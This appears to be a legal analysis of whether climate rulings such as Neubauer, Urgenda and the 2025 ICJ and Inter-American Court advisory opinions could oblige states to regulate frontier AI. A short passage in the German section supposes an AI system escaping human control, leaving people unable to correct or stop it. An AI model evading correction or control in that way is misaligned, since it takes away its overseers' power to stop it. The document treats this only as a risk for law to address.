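In 2024 parliament amended the climate statute, and at least four complaints followed. The court had apparently not decided them by early December 2026. More than 54,000 people joined one of them, according to Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024). Another, by Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) and several individuals, cites newer research that lowers estimates of the remaining carbon budgets. That could matter a lot, because in 2021 a gap of only a few hundred million tonnes and a wide margin of error kept the court from finding a violation of Article 20a. In a May 2026 brief for a third group, the law firm Baumann Rechtsanwälte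 (2026) argues that the amendment has weakened the mechanism for correcting missed targets. The court has also requested outside opinions, including the *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025) from the government's council of climate experts, the Expertenrat für Klimafragen.

More complaints arrived in the autumn of 2026. Four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe are challenging a new buildings law because it would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades (Kirchner 2026, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). On 30 November BUND, an environmental association that took part in the 2021 case, announced a complaint based on freedom rights against a law on carbon capture and storage. BUND and its fellow complainants are challenging three laws, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*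 (2026).

Complaints about particular laws may well conflict with the rule that complainants must challenge the whole framework. *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, notes that the court has not said whether repealing a single provision would need justification, as weakening the climate goal would. Legal scholars disagree about how far Article 20a forbids parliament to lower existing environmental standards.

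### Debt, pensions and species

The ruling offers some support for using the argument outside climate policy. The court based its idea that the constitution spreads freedom over time partly on its rulings on the euro rescue packages. Those rulings held that parliament must keep control of the budget and may not commit to burdens that would leave later parliaments without real choices.

*Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung*, a 2022 book by the constitutional lawyer Gregor Kirchhof, applies this idea to public debt and social security. A generation that borrows heavily or promises itself generous pensions also leaves the next one with less money and less choice. The usual objection is that debts and pensions, unlike CO2 emissions, are reversible, because a later parliament can raise taxes or change the pension formula. The Basic Law also limits borrowing, so judges have less need to create a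 limit themselves.

The loss of species is a closer match in some respects, because extinction is irreversible and Article 20a covers it. But biologists have no single unit for measuring biodiversity, so a court would struggle to say how much of it the country may still use up.

Frontier AI is further from Neubauer than any of these. Public debt can be quantified and is subject to a constitutional rule, and biodiversity at least falls under Article 20a.

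### Rebuilding the argument for AI

If several young Germans challenged the rules on frontier AI as too permissive, they would have to do so as individuals, because in 2021 the court dismissed the complaint of two environmental associations that wanted to act as advocates of nature.

Plaintiffs' strongest example is probably open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. In this respect a published model resembles CO2 in the air. If some published models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the state would have to guard against that misuse indefinitely. The available measures, such as monitoring powerful computers, checking the identity of people who buy laboratory supplies, and perhaps limiting the private running of AI, would affect nearly everyone. The state's duty to protect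 life would require some such measures, and judges would probably accept harsh ones. In November 2021 the court that decided Neubauer upheld pandemic curfews and school closures.

The complainants could also argue that training inspectors and developing reliable tests and safer designs takes years, as developing CO2-free transport does. If hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on an AI system before anyone discovers that it is unsafe, switching it off will restrict people's lives far more than early rules would have. The remedy could be modest, as in *Neubauer*. Parliament would have to specify in advance which capabilities trigger which duties, so that developers and users could prepare.

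The complainants would surely also want to raise loss of control, because people who can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that run their economy have permanently lost much of their freedom. This danger is graver but fits the precedent less well. The advance effect concerns restrictions that the state itself will lawfully impose because the constitution demands them. An AI system that escapes control is not a public authority, so protecting people from it falls under the state's protective duty. The complainants would then face the same tests, lenient toward the state, under which the Neubauer complainants failed to show a breach.

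### Where it breaks down

The open-models version still needs something like the carbon budget in Neubauer. The dangers of AI models cannot be added up like tonnes of CO2, and no law sets a limit on them. The EU's computing threshold does not work as a budget because it applies to each model separately, so training one model above it does not reduce the room for the next.

A claimant might reply that the exact size of the budget was never essential, since the judges said in 2021 that the statute would greatly reduce Germany's remaining room for emissions whatever that size was. But the judges knew that a limit existed and that present emissions were using it up. The 2022 order made this a condition, and it is hard to see how an AI complaint could meet it.

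The German constitution also has no equivalent of Article 20a for AI. That article, added in 1994, protects the "natural foundations of life", which might just cover an engineered disease that spreads through wildlife but do not cover AI in general. The court explained that the article exists because elections push politicians towards short-term thinking and future generations have no say in today's decisions. Both reasons would apply to AI almost unchanged, but they do not give judges the power to add a similar clause.

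The court said that the duty to protect life reinforces Article 20a, but the duty alone would be a weak substitute for that article in an AI case. It requires only that protective measures not fall badly short of their goal, so it does not make severe restrictions on AI unavoidable at any foreseeable date. Researchers may find ways to control powerful models, or a future parliament may accept the risk. In Neubauer, by contrast, CO2 emissions had to fall to net zero eventually, and the court was unsure only how severe the burden would be.

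Developers and users can also invoke freedom against AI regulation. A rule that developers need a permit before training a model restricts them immediately, and the state has to justify it. The Basic Law protects developers' choice of occupation, their property and scientific research, and it protects users' general freedom to act as they please. People who emit CO2 have such rights too, but Article 20a gives those rights less weight as warming increases, and nothing comparable applies to developers' rights.

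Developers could also use Neubauer's argument, because rules that delay new medicines or drive research out of the country also narrow what people will be able to do in 2040, and some of that loss may be permanent. In the climate case, the judges could use a constitutional goal to determine whose future freedom was at stake and what threatened it. Without such a goal, a court would have to choose between two guesses about the future, and it would very likely leave the choice to parliament. According to the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the Federal Constitutional Court gives parliament especially wide leeway on complex subjects that are still developing.

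*Neubauer* gives only limited support to the procedural minimum that *Urgenda* suggests. The research service says Parliament must establish the relevant facts carefully before it can claim this leeway, but in *Neubauer* the Federal Constitutional Court held that Article 20a creates no separate duty to investigate the facts or give reasons, at least in a case of that kind. A German complaint would also face a problem with EU law. The court was able to apply the Basic Law to the climate statute because EU law did not fully determine the statute's content. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are themselves EU law, and where EU law settles a matter completely, the court generally applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead.

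### Using the idea in London or Amsterdam

The European Convention on Human Rights protects particular freedoms and has no general freedom of action like the German one. This difference matters because the German judges relied on the fact that almost everything people do involves some CO2. The association in the example claim would have to base its argument on the right to private life under Article 8, which is broad but covers less than a general freedom of action. The Dutch constitution requires the authorities to protect the environment, but it also bars judges from reviewing whether statutes comply with it.

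The association could still use *Neubauer*'s point about time to support a claim built on *Urgenda*. The German judges cited the Dutch Supreme Court when they said that a very short transition would restrict freedom enormously. If the British government says it will regulate frontier AI once the evidence is clearer, the association can ask what it would then have to do in a hurry and who would be affected. A judge could require an answer without knowing the size of any budget.

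## Using the duty to prevent harm, as stated by the International Court of Justice

*Urgenda* and *Neubauer* both depended on a quantity, an emissions target or a carbon budget, that has no counterpart for AI. Under an older duty in international law, which requires no such quantity, a state must use the means at its disposal to stop activities under its control from seriously damaging other states or shared areas. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied this duty, known as the duty to prevent significant harm, to climate change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues on a different basis in international law that states are already obliged to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI.

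The association in the example claim could not sue on the duty to prevent harm itself. States owe that duty to each other, and the International Court of Justice noted that individuals can invoke a state's responsibility only where a particular treaty or other legal instrument allows it. But the association could ask a national judge to interpret the Convention rights in light of the duty, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in *Urgenda*. The International Court of Justice encouraged this by holding that human rights law, environmental treaties and customary law "inform each other".

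### The questions and the sources of law

The UN General Assembly asked the court what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for the benefit of other states and of present and future generations. It also asked what legal consequences follow when states cause significant harm to the climate by breaching those obligations. The court answered in general terms and did not judge any particular state.

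In the text the United Nations published, the judges find that states have obligations under three main bodies of law. The climate treaties require states, among other things, to prepare emissions plans that reflect their highest possible ambition. Customary international law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, imposes a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and a duty to cooperate in protecting it. Human rights law requires states to protect the climate because people cannot fully enjoy their rights to life and health without that protection.

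The court held that customary international law applies alongside the climate treaties, rejecting several states' argument that the treaties, as carefully negotiated compromises, displaced all other rules. Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that custom therefore still binds the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement. This helps a claim about AI, because no treaty limits frontier AI and a claimant may have only custom to rely on. But the judges used the climate treaties to work out what custom requires, and thought that a state that fully complied with the treaties probably came close to complying with custom too. A judge in an AI case would have no comparable treaty as a guide.

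### What due diligence requires

The duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, so the court judges a state's efforts rather than their result. A state that did everything it reasonably could is not responsible if harm occurs anyway, but one that did too little can be in breach before any harm occurs.

How much a state must do depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, taken together. For climate change the court called the standard "stringent". It described these elements:

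| Element | What a state must do |
|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement | Regulate public and private operators by law, monitor them and enforce the rules |
| Science | Actively seek the information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm is |
| Standards | Take current international standards into account, including non-binding ones |
| Capability | Do more if it has more money, expertise and administrative capacity |
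| Precaution | Not put off preventive action because the science is uncertain |
| Risk assessment | Assess the effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead |
| Consultation | Notify and consult other states where this is necessary to prevent the harm |

Most of this list would suit the example claim. If a government has to seek out the science, it arguably needs a legal power to examine models, and the UK government has no such power. The court's non-binding standards can also include "recommended technical norms and practices", so the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI could carry some weight even in the UK.

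The word "stringent" is harder to apply to AI. The court chose it because the IPCC's reports had "indisputably established" the risk to the climate. The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI is still disputed, so a judge would probably start from a lower standard, though even that would require some assessment of the risk.

The British government would certainly object that rules in one country achieve little while others do nothing. The court treated this as a reason for states to work together, which they have a separate duty to do. They need not conclude a treaty, but they must make good faith efforts to find some form of collective action. The UK could point to the Bletchley summit, which it hosted, but it would have more trouble explaining why it declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025.

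### When failing to regulate companies is a wrongful act

Some states told the court that private companies produce greenhouse gases and that international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's own. The court replied in paragraphs 427 and 428 that the wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. Due diligence requires states to regulate private actors, so a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, even if the company's conduct is not attributed to it.

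On this reasoning a claimant has to show that:

- the state has a duty covering this kind of danger,
- the company's activity is within the state's jurisdiction or control,
- the state could reasonably have taken regulatory measures against the danger, and
- it did not take them.

The claimant does not have to prove that the failure caused any damage, unless it wants compensation or another form of reparation.

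Foster describes the duty to regulate private actors as the opinion's "golden thread". This duty would also be the easiest part of the opinion to apply to AI, because the reasoning behind it is not specific to climate. As one precedent, the judges cited the court's 1980 judgment against Iran, which had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. If a duty to prevent harm from frontier AI exists, the British government could not escape it by saying that Google DeepMind is a private company.

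### From smelter fumes to software

Whether the duty applies to AI is less clear. The duty began with a metal smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no country may let people use its territory in a way that causes such damage in another country, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

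The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

Later cases turned this into a rule about the environment. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control, such as the high seas. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on their shared river, the court traced the duty back to *Corfu Channel* but stated it as a duty to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It added that a state has not been diligent if it allows a project that could do such damage without first assessing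 its effects.

This leaves a narrow rule about the environment and a broad one about the rights of other states. The 2025 opinion concerns the narrow rule, which applies to few of the harms from AI. It covers emissions from the power stations that supply data centres, and might cover an engineered disease that spreads through wildlife. A claim based on either harm would not get the association safety rules for frontier AI in general.

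The broad rule from *Corfu Channel* would cover some cyberattacks on other countries. But it requires the state to know about the harmful activity, and a government that lets a company train a model whose dangers are uncertain knows much less than Albania did. Governments also disagree about how far the rule applies in cyberspace. The Dutch government told parliament in 2019 that it regards due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. The British government said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. An association suing the Netherlands could therefore quote the Dutch government's position in support of its case, but in a suit against the UK it would have to argue against the British one.

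Draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 fall between the two rules and may suit AI better than either. They cover hazardous activities whose physical consequences could cause significant harm across borders to people, property or the environment, and they expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. They also require such activities to have the state's prior authorisation. Of the demands in the example claim, this is the one *Urgenda* supports least. However, the articles are not a treaty, and it is uncertain how much of them is customary international law. A government could also object that a model's worst physical effects would usually result from what somebody else does with it.

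There are decent reasons to extend the duty to AI. Death from a virus that a laboratory and a language model produced abroad is as serious a harm as death from a foreign smelter's pollution. But the International Court of Justice stressed in its climate opinion that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". A national judge would probably be at least as cautious.

### The argument from precaution

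Druzin and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by starting from the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they cannot rule it out, and the damage would be irreversible.
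2. Precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.
3. It obliges states to act against uncertain threats and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain dangers, including those that private companies create.
5. States must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI and regulate the companies that develop it.

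A later section discusses how much evidence the first premise needs. The other premises are about law, and the 2025 opinion helps to test them.

To support the second premise, the three scholars show that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also provide for precaution. The EU's General Court has recognised precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety. The scholars add that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns.

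Druzin and colleagues may be right about where the law on precaution is heading, but they describe it as further along than it is. Much of the evidence for this is in their own footnotes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body thought that precaution had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law, and in 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle or as custom. The International Court of Justice has since given precaution more authority, but only as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. It used the phrase "approach or principle", which avoids taking sides in a long dispute about the term, and it quoted the Rio wording, which refers to the environment.

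The third premise has stronger legal support. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state breaches due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice adopted this statement in 2025. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, the European Court of Human Rights referred to precaution when it found that Romania had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public.

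In all these cases, however, the state already had a duty to protect something, and precaution only affected how much it had to do. The International Court of Justice wrote that precaution "guides States" in fulfilling the duty to prevent harm, but did not treat it as a separate duty. Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stronger version of precaution, in which developers would have to prove that their products are safe. They concede that this version lacks sufficient international support, and the court declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*.

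### Starting from the right to life

The fourth premise can largely make up for these weaknesses, because the right to life imposes a binding duty that is not confined to the environment. The right appears in the European Convention and in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. The threat does not have to come from a person, since the Strasbourg court has applied the duty to mudslides. An AI system would therefore not fall outside the duty just because it acted on its own.

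Druzin and colleagues also rely on the Strasbourg cases about dangerous activities, in which the court requires rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". If a judge accepted that training a frontier model is such an activity, these cases, unlike *Urgenda*, would support the demand for official permission.

The UN precedents are less helpful than they look. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for climate change and other environmental harm, not for every danger. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which Druzin and colleagues cite, islanders from the Torres Strait complained that rising seas would make their home uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years. They won on their rights to home, family life and culture. The Committee also considered the threat that the islands would become uninhabitable, but its majority found no violation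 of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to make frontier AI safe.

The association's argument is therefore more convincing if it starts from the right to life and uses precaution only to explain why uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The 2025 opinion partly supports this version. The judges held that protecting human rights from climate change may require states to regulate private actors, but they had first established from the IPCC's reports that climate change was already harming people.

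### Excessive burdens and lost benefits

If any chance of extinction above zero obliged states to regulate, the duty would have almost no limit. Someone could demand rules against sending radio signals to other stars, for example, in case hostile aliens detect them. Combining probability with severity does not solve this, because extinction is so severe that a minute probability might be enough. The law has two better limits. First, there must be plausible indications of the risk, which requires evidence and not just a story that nobody can disprove. Second, the Strasbourg court does not let the duty to protect life impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

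Critics of AI regulation also argue that precaution overlooks what people would lose. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues discuss, contrasts the certain benefits of AI with a risk that experts disagree about, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein gives the classic version of this criticism, which is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because every course of action carries some risk.

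Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also distinguish the Rio Declaration's cost-effective measures from cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety, so a state does not first have to prove that this level is worth more than what it gives up to reach it.

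This is a fair answer to people who want no regulation, but it does not help a judge decide how much regulation is enough. Both sides can also invoke the right to life. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life, and people may die if a rule delays a new medicine. The objection has little force against requiring developers to assess their models, which the leading developers have already promised to do, but more against making them wait for permission before every large training run.

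### A claim against the United States

A similar argument against the United States, which has been a party to the Covenant since 1992, appeared in a 2023 post on an online forum. In its 2023 plan for AI research, the White House acknowledged an existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The government also knew that companies such as OpenAI were trying to build it. According to the post, the threat was therefore reasonably foreseeable, and the government may be violating Article 6 by not licensing and supervising the work.

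The White House plan is good evidence that officials had heard of the danger, but weaker evidence that they considered it likely enough to count as foreseeable in law. An association suing the UK could similarly cite a September 2023 speech to the UN in which Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The practical obstacles to using the Covenant against the United States are worse. The US government disputes that the Covenant obliges it to control private companies or to protect people in other countries. Individuals cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about the United States, because it has not joined the protocol that would let them. Another state could complain if both states have accepted the procedure for such complaints, but if they do not settle, the Committee can only report the facts, not rule on whether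 there was a violation. Such a complaint would attract attention but would be unlikely to change American law. American courts would not help much either, because the United States declared when it ratified the Covenant that the main articles do not take effect in its courts without further legislation.

### Precaution as a defence

Precaution can also help a state defend its regulations. In a 2001 ruling on France's asbestos ban, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The EU's Court of Justice likewise lets member states restrict the free movement of goods when studies leave the extent of a health risk uncertain.

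If the UK required developers to get a licence, and another government complained that this was an unfair barrier to trade in services, the UK could use the asbestos ruling by analogy. A government can act on the view of experts who think frontier AI is dangerous, even if other experts disagree. But in an earlier dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the Appellate Body refused to let precaution override the text of a trade agreement, and the European Communities lost because they had not based their ban on a proper risk assessment.

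Druzin and colleagues distinguish this weaker meaning of precaution from the one that compels states to act. In the example claim, the trade rulings would help the association if the government argued that trade law prevented it from regulating. They would not show that the government had to regulate, because a rule that lets France ban asbestos does not oblige other states to ban it.

### Asking the court about AI

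The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice directly about AI, since under Article 96 of the UN Charter it may request an advisory opinion on "any legal question". UN agencies authorised by the Assembly can also ask, but only about matters within their field. The Assembly would be the safer choice, because in 1996 the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons on the ground that it fell outside the agency's field.

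Law students in the Pacific began the campaign for the climate request, and Vanuatu took it up with the support of a core group of 17 countries. The General Assembly adopted the request by consensus on 29 March 2023, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023). States then made written and oral submissions, and the Court gave its opinion almost 28 months after the request, a period in which frontier AI could change a great deal.

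A request about AI does not need consensus. The Assembly asked for its own opinion on nuclear weapons in 1994 even though the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The most likely sponsors are countries that have no leading AI developers but would suffer in any catastrophe, much as small island states were for the climate request. That request listed treaties and principles for the court to consider. A request about AI could list the right to life and due diligence but no treaty that limits the technology, so its sponsors would have to word the question carefully.

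A limited search found no proposals for such an opinion from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. The closest was a September 2024 open letter from the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, and two partners. Its 230 signatories asked the president of the General Assembly for a special session on artificial general intelligence, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024). A special session would be a political debate and would not settle what the law requires.

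Asking the court for an opinion on AI would also be risky for campaigners. In 1996 the judges could not agree on whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and a similarly inconclusive opinion on AI would give every government something to quote in its defence. Even a favourable opinion needs political support afterwards. In May 2026, according to the Pacific news service PINA, Vanuatu was leading negotiations on a resolution to follow up the climate opinion, and UN experts were worried about attempts to block discussion of it. The draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), lists the Netherlands as a sponsor but not the UK.

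## Using the Inter-American Court's environment and climate opinions

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion mostly described duties that states owe to each other. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in advisory opinions on the environment (2017) and the climate (2025), said that states owe several of the same duties to people. Neither opinion binds a British or Dutch judge, but the association in the example claim could still use them. They set out in unusual detail how a government should supervise a dangerous industry, and some of that detail has little to do with the environment.

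### The 2017 opinion

In March 2016 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what the American Convention on Human Rights requires when large infrastructure projects could damage the Caribbean Sea and the lives of people on its coasts and islands. The court chose to address the environment as a whole, not only the Caribbean, in its opinion *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), known as OC-23/17.

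The court treated the right to a healthy environment as a separate right, which states owe to present and future generations. It protects forests, rivers and seas for their own sake, even without proof of a risk to people. That would be a great advantage in an AI case, where the risk to people is the hardest thing to prove, but the right covers only dangers to the environment.

The judges' reasoning about the rights to life and to personal integrity, meaning physical and mental well-being, is more useful. They derived duties of prevention, precaution and cooperation from these rights, along with procedural duties such as giving people access to information. Druzin and colleagues have to show that precaution is a general principle of international law before they can rely on it. The Inter-American Court bases precaution on the right to life, which is a firmer basis, although the judges were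 discussing environmental damage.

A state may be responsible for what private parties do if it failed to regulate, supervise or monitor them. This applies only if its authorities knew or should have known of a "real and imminent danger" to the life of a specific person or group and failed to take reasonable measures against it. There must also be a causal link between the environmental damage and the harm to life or integrity. An association worried about frontier AI would find this test harder to meet than the one in *Urgenda*, because a danger to everybody may not count as a danger to a specific group.

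The judges also cited the UN's International Law Commission, which takes the view that a state need not prevent risks nobody could foresee but has a continuing duty to identify activities that carry a significant risk. A government with no power to examine frontier models would have trouble meeting that duty.

### Harm to people in other countries

A state owes human rights duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. The Strasbourg court makes exceptions mainly where a state controls a foreign area or the person concerned. The Inter-American Court went further for environmental damage that crosses borders. It held that a person abroad is within a state's jurisdiction if events on that state's territory caused the violation of the person's rights. It reasoned that the state has effective control over the activity and can stop it from doing harm.

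The Convention's drafting history gave them some support. An early draft covered people who were in a state's territory "and subject to" its jurisdiction, but the conference that adopted the Convention in 1969 removed the reference to territory.

Suppose a model trained in Brazil helped someone start an epidemic in Peru. Under the court's reasoning, Peruvians might be able to hold Brazil to its duties under the Convention. One of the court's conclusions is broad enough to cover this, since it obliges states to keep activities on their territory from affecting the rights of people inside or outside it. But Colombia asked about environmental obligations, and the judges called jurisdiction abroad exceptional and said courts should interpret it narrowly. Causation would also be harder to prove than with an oil spill, because a person in Peru chose to misuse the model.

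### The 2025 opinion

Chile and Colombia requested the second opinion, OC-32/25, in January 2023. More than 600 participants submitted written observations, a record according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025). The court adopted the opinion on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July.

*Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' official summary of its climate opinion, reports that the court relied mainly on the IPCC to find that the world faces a climate emergency, marked by urgent need for action, severe impacts and complex responses. The court then derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. The new right protects each person's ability to live in a climate system free of dangerous human interference, as well as the collective interest of present and future generations. States must distribute the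 burden of climate action so that it does not fall disproportionately on people now or in the future, an idea close to *Neubauer*.

Enhanced due diligence, a stricter form of the duty to make responsible efforts, is the standard most likely to extend beyond climate change. Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) links the strictness to the severity and urgency of the danger and the need for up-to-date information. A state must assess the risks in depth, take ambitious preventive measures, monitor their effects and account for its actions. It must also regulate and supervise companies' efforts to avoid harm.

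States' duties concerning companies are fairly concrete. States must urge every company based or operating on their territory to act on climate change. They must pass laws requiring companies to look for risks to human rights and the climate throughout their value chains, from suppliers to customers, and to disclose and reduce emissions. They must also discourage greenwashing and undue corporate influence on politics and regulation.

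Before a project with significant emissions goes ahead, the state must assess its effect on the climate. The rules for such assessments have to specify:

- which activities and impacts they cover,
- how the assessment works and who is responsible for it,
- how the authorities will use the results in approving the project, and
- what happens if somebody ignores the procedure or the conditions of approval.

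The judges held that people have a right to benefit from measures based on the best available science. To qualify, research should be current and peer reviewed, acknowledge its uncertainties, and let others reproduce its results from published, non-confidential data. States must also produce information about the danger and publish it regularly. These requirements would be hard to meet for AI because developers hold much of the evidence about their models and keep much of it confidential.

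A state that weakens its climate policy in a way that harms human rights must justify the step on objective criteria and show that it is exceptional, necessary and proportionate.

### How the judges voted

Seven judges took part in the opinion, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) recorded a separate vote on each conclusion. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far each conclusion depends on environmental rights.

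| Conclusion | Vote | Tied to environmental rights? |
|---|---|---|
| States must use enhanced due diligence | 7–0 | Partly: the duty is general, but the climate emergency made it stricter |
| States must pass the necessary laws | 7–0 | No |
| States must cooperate in good faith | 7–0 | No |
| States must produce and publish information | 7–0 | No |
| States must regulate companies, supervise emissions and assess projects | 6–1 | Partly: the court used the right to a healthy climate, but similar duties follow from the right to life |
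| People have a right to measures based on the best available science | 6–1 | No |
| The right to a healthy climate protects present and future humanity, and nature | 5–2 | Yes |
| States must ensure access to justice, with suitable rules on standing and evidence | 4–3 | Mostly no |
| Recognising nature as a holder of rights strengthens its protection | 4–3 | Yes |
| The ban on irreversible damage to the common ecosystem is a peremptory norm | 4–3 | Yes |

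Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg dissented, at least in part, on every conclusion in the table that was not unanimous. The court's president, Nancy Hernández López, joined her on the last four, and Humberto Sierra Porto on the last three. At least six judges therefore supported most of what an AI claimant would want to borrow. The exception is access to justice, where the majority favoured broad standing and flexible rules of evidence, including a reversed burden of proof in some cases.

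Hernández López (2025), in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, objected to rights for nature because the American Convention defines a person as a human being. She thinks the court can act only where there is an identified or identifiable victim. Her view would also make it harder to bring an AI claim entirely on behalf of people not yet born.

### The ban on irreversible damage

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the bans on torture and genocide. The court's majority added to these norms a ban on human conduct that may irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. No international court had explicitly done this before, according to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025).

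The majority relied mainly on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts should interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose. It reasoned that international law already has peremptory rules that protect human beings, and that these rules would achieve little on a planet that could not support healthy life. The law must therefore also absolutely forbid conduct that would leave the planet in that condition.

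Hernández López replied that a norm becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, and that states have not done so here. Even the Paris Agreement leaves them wide discretion. Environmental duties are mostly duties of due diligence, and impact assessments allow some damage, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban. She would instead have called the duties *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes them to the whole international community, as the International Court of Justice did in its own climate opinion. DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* also finds gaps in the majority's reasoning.

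If the argument from effectiveness is sound, it seems to apply to human extinction from AI as well, since nobody could enjoy any right afterwards. But it would apply equally to a large nuclear war, and the International Court of Justice did not rule out every use of nuclear weapons in 1996. A cautious national judge is unlikely to accept such a far-reaching argument when it takes no account of what states have agreed to.

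The ban is also worded to protect the common ecosystem, so an engineered virus that killed most people but left the forests and oceans intact might not breach it. The association would do better to leave this finding out of its case.

### A duty for frontier AI

Apart from its environmental parts, the court's reasoning rests on the state's general duty to protect people's rights from private parties. The court had long applied that duty in other fields. In *Gonzales Lluy v. Ecuador* (2015), which it cited in 2017, a three-year-old girl had contracted HIV from a transfusion of blood from a Red Cross blood bank. The court held Ecuador responsible because it had not supervised the service properly.

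For frontier AI, the general elements of the two opinions would require a government to:

- identify which AI activities carry a significant risk to life, and keep that assessment up to date,
- pass a law that tells developers what to do about the risk, and give an authority the means to check that they do it,
- require an assessment before a developer begins an especially risky activity, and decide in the light of it whether to approve the activity,
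- publish what it learns, including the uncertainties, while protecting confidential data,
- justify any later weakening of the rules, and
- cooperate with other governments, which the court considers especially important for any problem that needs a collective solution.

This duty would suit the example claim better than *Urgenda* does. A requirement for official permission follows fairly directly from the rules on impact assessment. A requirement for outside testing has weaker support, but the association could cite the state's duty to monitor companies and the court's statement that states must encourage independent scientific institutions to participate. Nothing in the list amounts to a ban or sets a tolerable level of risk, so a government could still largely decide how strict to be.

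It is less clear what would trigger the duty. The judges could demand enhanced care on climate change because they had already concluded from the IPCC's reports that there was an emergency. The association can argue that an AI catastrophe would be at least as severe and that the technology is moving faster, but it would have to show this with evidence that often falls short of the court's own criteria for good science.

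As with the opinion from The Hague, a judge would more likely start from ordinary due diligence, and the first item on the list is the easiest to defend on that basis.

### Legal force and geographical reach

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the opinions carry. CEJIL's *La Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos frente a la emergencia climática* (2025), a guide from a human rights organisation, argues that they bind every member of the Organization of American States (OAS), including states that have not joined the American Convention. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was more cautious in 2017, holding that its opinion had "legal relevance" for all members. It also held that the authorities of states that have joined the Convention must check their conduct against the treaty as the court interprets it, including in advisory opinions. In 2025 it restated this duty and stressed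 that the new opinion's standards apply to every state in the inter-American system. A judge in Chile or Colombia therefore has good reason to follow an advisory opinion, although nobody can enforce it as a judgment.

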